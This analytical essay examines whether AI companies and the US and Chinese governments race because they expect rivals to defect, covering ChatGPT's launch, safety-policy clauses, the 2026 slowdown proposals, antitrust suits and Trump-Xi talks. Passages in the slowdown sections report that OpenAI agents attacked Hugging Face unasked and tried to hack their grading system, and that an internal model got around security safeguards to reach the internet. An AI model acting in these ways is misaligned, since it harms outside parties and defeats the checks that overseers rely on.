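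Rivals' budgets also affected how ambitious OpenAI tried to look. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. In an email that Fortune (2024) quotes, Musk objected that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and suggested saying $1 billion. Donations to OpenAI as a nonprofit fell far short of that, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

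### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better candidate for a self-fulfilling expectation. The Atlantic reported a year later that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and they hurried to release one first.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It explained in March 2023 that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Google was also keeping a chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public, partly because it feared that the system's mistakes would damage its reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers declared a "code red". Anthropic and Google both released chatbots in March 2023.

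All four facts seem to hold here, at least for the timing of releases. OpenAI's leaders took a rival's ability to release a chatbot as a sign that it was about to release one. Anthropic's restraint couldn't reassure them because Anthropic hadn't announced it.

The third fact is the weakest. Google had already let small groups try LaMDA, and Anthropic needed revenue to pay for its research, so both would probably have released chatbots within a year or two anyway. OpenAI also wanted to learn from users, and it didn't expect the launch to attract so many. OpenAI's fear of being second probably brought forward a race to sell chatbots, but the research race was already under way.

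### Anthropic's reasons for competing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for building a technology he considers dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he draws on the familiar expectation about rivals, arguing that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. His other reason is that a careful company can change how its rivals behave.

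Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this second idea a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, as many do, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

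Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade, because he thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate and a company could promote them while in second place. He also suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, which would do some good if it led them to adopt it.

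Amodei's account makes it harder to argue that rivals would race whatever Anthropic did. If they copy its safety practices to compete for staff, they may well copy its speed to compete for customers. The ChatGPT episode suggests that companies respond to their rivals on both safety and speed, though a company could respond only on safety.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have also written their expectations about one another into their safety policies.

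| Date | Policy | What it provided about rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and help it instead. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's revised policy | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. |
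| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. |
| February 2026 | Version 3 of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. |

Between September 2023 and February 2026, the condition for relaxing changed from an emergency such as a rogue state to an ordinary competitor, and then to the lack of a significant lead.

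OpenAI's 2025 clause depends on what a rival has done, not on what OpenAI expects it to do. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not add much to the overall risk. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. If every company followed such a clause, one careless release could lead the others to weaken their safeguards towards the careless company's level, but not below it.

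The reasoning behind the clause is that once one dangerous system is available without safeguards, a second adds little harm. RAND's model of the race between countries includes a similar assumption. This is more plausible when both systems help people make the same weapon than when the second might escape its developer's control, which would add a separate chance of disaster.

The clause is also a poor way to deter a rival from defecting, because lower safeguards would mostly harm the public rather than the company that defected first.

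Anthropic's change in February 2026 is closer to the debate's opening argument, because Anthropic did not wait for a particular rival to defect. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were blazing ahead. The first fact of the test therefore holds, but the second is less certain, because Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors that month, and a company with that much to repay has reasons to avoid a promise to stop, whatever its rivals do.

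The fourth fact requires a response from rivals, which is also hard to find. Anthropic had never had to stop development under its pledge, so removing the pledge changed what rivals could expect in a future emergency more than it changed any behavior they could observe. The new policy still reveals something about Anthropic's payoffs. A company that will pause only with a large lead is afraid of being overtaken, and it should find restraint easiest when it is ahead.

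### What Washington and Beijing expect of each other

American leaders usually say that China will build the most powerful AI if the United States doesn't. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

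Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep China out of global decisions about the technology. So Washington's fear of being overtaken by China exists alongside a fear in Beijing that the United States will use safety as a reason to keep China behind.

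Amodei's proposal gives Beijing some grounds for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. He therefore supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

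Amodei thinks these controls make restraint safer, since a country with a longer lead can slow down without falling behind. The Chinese government sees them as a demand to accept permanent inferiority, much like the 60% ratio that Japanese officers resented. China's natural response is to build its own chips, which Americans may then see as proof that it was racing all along.

#### Whether China is racing towards the same goal

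The Chinese government wants to lead in AI, but it is less clear that it wants to be first to build superintelligence. In 2017 it set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and industries would use AI, with the first targets due in 2027. A government could pursue both aims without believing that any single system would determine which country leads.

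The founder of DeepSeek has said that the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said the same of his company in 2025. These statements weaken the claim that nobody in China is trying to build AGI, though they don't show what the government would pay for or permit.

#### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an AI race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. If officials say that one country will win, they make it harder to discuss safety with the other side and easier to justify haste. Such talk could therefore help start a race that did not yet exist. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Americans were describing a contest for superintelligence that China had not joined.

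Two objections weaken the evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The first is that a government can race without talking about it. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while publicly supporting a ban, so China's official language is weak evidence of its plans. The second is that rhetoric may follow decisions that companies and armed forces have already made for other reasons. Neither objection shows that talk of a race is harmless. Chinese officials can hear American politicians describe AI as a contest that only one country can win, and they have to plan for the possibility that the politicians mean it.

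American controls on chip exports offer a partial test of whether expecting a rival to defect makes it defect. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, arguing mainly that they would strengthen China's armed forces. In May 2024, China created a state fund worth about $47.5 billion for its chip industry, its largest yet. The controls probably made self-sufficiency more urgent for China. But China had set up similar funds in 2014 and 2019, so it would have pursued its own chips even without the controls.

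This resembles the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, where American action probably enlarged a programme that would have existed anyway. It is also evidence about chips rather than superintelligence, since a country may want its own chips to protect its economy from foreign pressure even if it has no interest in being first to AGI.

### How the companies came to discuss a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter about competitive pressure. Many such employees own shares in their companies, so a public complaint about competition goes against their financial interests, but they don't decide when to train a model.

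That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the system grading their performance. He thinks a more capable group with similar motives could cause catastrophic damage, and that other companies should act as if the incident had happened to them.

By 19 August, the most advanced companies seemed to have paused. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The White House planned to examine advanced models before their release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

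On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what poorly controlled agents might do. Neither reason depended on what he expected rivals to do. He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

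Rivals matter more in his plan, which has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It is also the easiest for a company to take alone. The second step would slow Anthropic down, and Amodei wanted its rivals to slow down too.

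### What rivals said and what they did

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied the same day and said they agreed, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

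Musk's version would leave out the restraint that Amodei most wanted. A company that keeps improving its models but delays their release can still use the unreleased models to develop better ones. Rivals would also find it harder to judge its progress.

The AI leaders had all agreed in public, or said "Dove" in Baliga and Sjöström's terms, but doing so required little of them. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, and that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

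#### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI gave stronger evidence of restraint later that month, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a "real competitive cost" and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. A company that always raced when unsure what its rivals were doing would not have paused.

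But OpenAI had a reason to pause that was unrelated to its rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Even a company determined to win might stop to repair such a fault, because another breach could do it more harm than a delay. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to lose time after an incident, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so without one.

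#### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz reports that he called the decision a precaution and denied that an incident had prompted it. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause.

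Anthropic also did some of the work the delay was meant to allow. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

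The delay was short, however. Anthropic put off the training by at least six weeks. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI trails American AI by six to seven months, so six weeks is about a fifth of that gap. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

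Anthropic was in a good position to wait. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described it as winning the race. On 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News. New shareholders might have pressed it to hurry, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't set its pace by profit alone. But a rich company in the lead risks little by waiting six weeks, and Anthropic's February policy had already implied that it would pause only from such a position.

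#### A two-week speed limit

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz reports that Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The two-week wait slows development proportionally more when development is already fast. If the wait held up all other work, it would lengthen a four-month development cycle by about 12%. If AI cut the cycle to two weeks, the wait would double it. No company could then complete more than 26 cycles a year, however capable its models became. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

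#### Whether anyone slowed down in response

OpenAI replied to Anthropic within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They suggested requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Press accounts of the reply do not mention a matching delay.

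OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. NDTV Profit says OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The information was commercially sensitive, so publishing it had a downside for OpenAI. If OpenAI and its rivals had all accepted a threshold, rivals could use the information to help check whether OpenAI was respecting it. Without an agreed threshold, they would mainly learn how strong OpenAI was, and a rival that found it was close behind might hurry.

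It is difficult to tell whether other companies slowed down during these pauses or used them to catch up. OpenAI stopped two months before Anthropic put off its own next large training run, so the two delays were not a coordinated halt. New products are a poor guide, because a company may have trained a model months before releasing it. The best evidence would be how much computing power each company used for training each week, which companies don't normally publish. The evaluators that Anthropic has let in could find out, but only at companies that also give them access.

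Both companies also made promises that don't depend on what their rivals do. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of the future. A company that keeps such a promise is not committed to racing. But each company decides for itself when the condition is met, and Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If he thought AI was too dangerous to build and that China would build it anyway, those two commitments would conflict.

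### The case against letting the leaders set the pace

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but doubts that the companies should regulate themselves. He blames the recklessness on a race for market share and investors' money. On his account, much of the industry fails the second part of the four-part test, because companies would hurry even if they trusted each other.

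A slowdown would also help Anthropic and OpenAI keep their lead by denying competitors the chance to overtake them. Evaluators and safety tests also cost a small firm a larger share of its budget. A smaller company might therefore object to a shared limit on the pace of development even if it took the danger seriously. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard has the same payoffs and races because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

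Amodei now wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. His reason, quoted by UA.News, is that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. Such a law would not bind foreign companies.

#### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over the companies' public agreement. They claim that the exchange of 12 September was an illegal agreement to compete less, and that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent paying users across the United States.

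Huamani reports that Amodei's essay had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to let rivals hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

The suit does not show that the companies slowed down or agreed to do so. By 16 November, the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling did not address whether an agreement existed.

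But the threat of liability can make suspicion harder to overcome. If companies want to slow down only when their rivals do, they have to ask those rivals what they intend, and a court might treat that conversation as evidence of a conspiracy. They can still act separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but then each has to guess whether the others will follow.

In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under California's unfair competition law. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they want a judge to prevent all five from developing or deploying new models. If they won, none of the five would have to fear that another would get ahead while it paused. The ruling would not bind companies outside the case, so the fear of China would remain.

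### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about the technology. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

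The channel could prevent a government from mistaking a break-in by AI agents for an attack ordered by its rival. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems as OpenAI's had broken into websites. The government responsible would need a way to convince the other that it had not ordered the break-in. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

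On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. These plans could make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but none would limit how fast either country develops AI.

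The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt whether the guardrails and the export restrictions had the same purpose.

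The two governments also took different public positions that day. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Xi's appeal is not strong evidence that China would hold back, because a country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader, and Xi announced no limit on Chinese development.

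China was only one of Trump's reasons for opposing global regulation of AI. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, he describes AI as the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and says he doesn't want to destroy its potential. Someone who opposes limits because he expects prosperity from AI would still oppose them if China stopped. But Trump also expected defection, telling CBS News that same month that China would have the technology if America didn't. It is unclear from his speeches which reason matters more to him, and he may not need to choose while both are reasons to move fast.

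Confidence may have helped the talks more than fear did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump felt freer to approve discussions of AI because he believed the United States was ahead. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump's reasons, the talks depend on a lead that Chinese companies are trying to erase, and the talks might become harder to continue just as the race becomes more dangerous.
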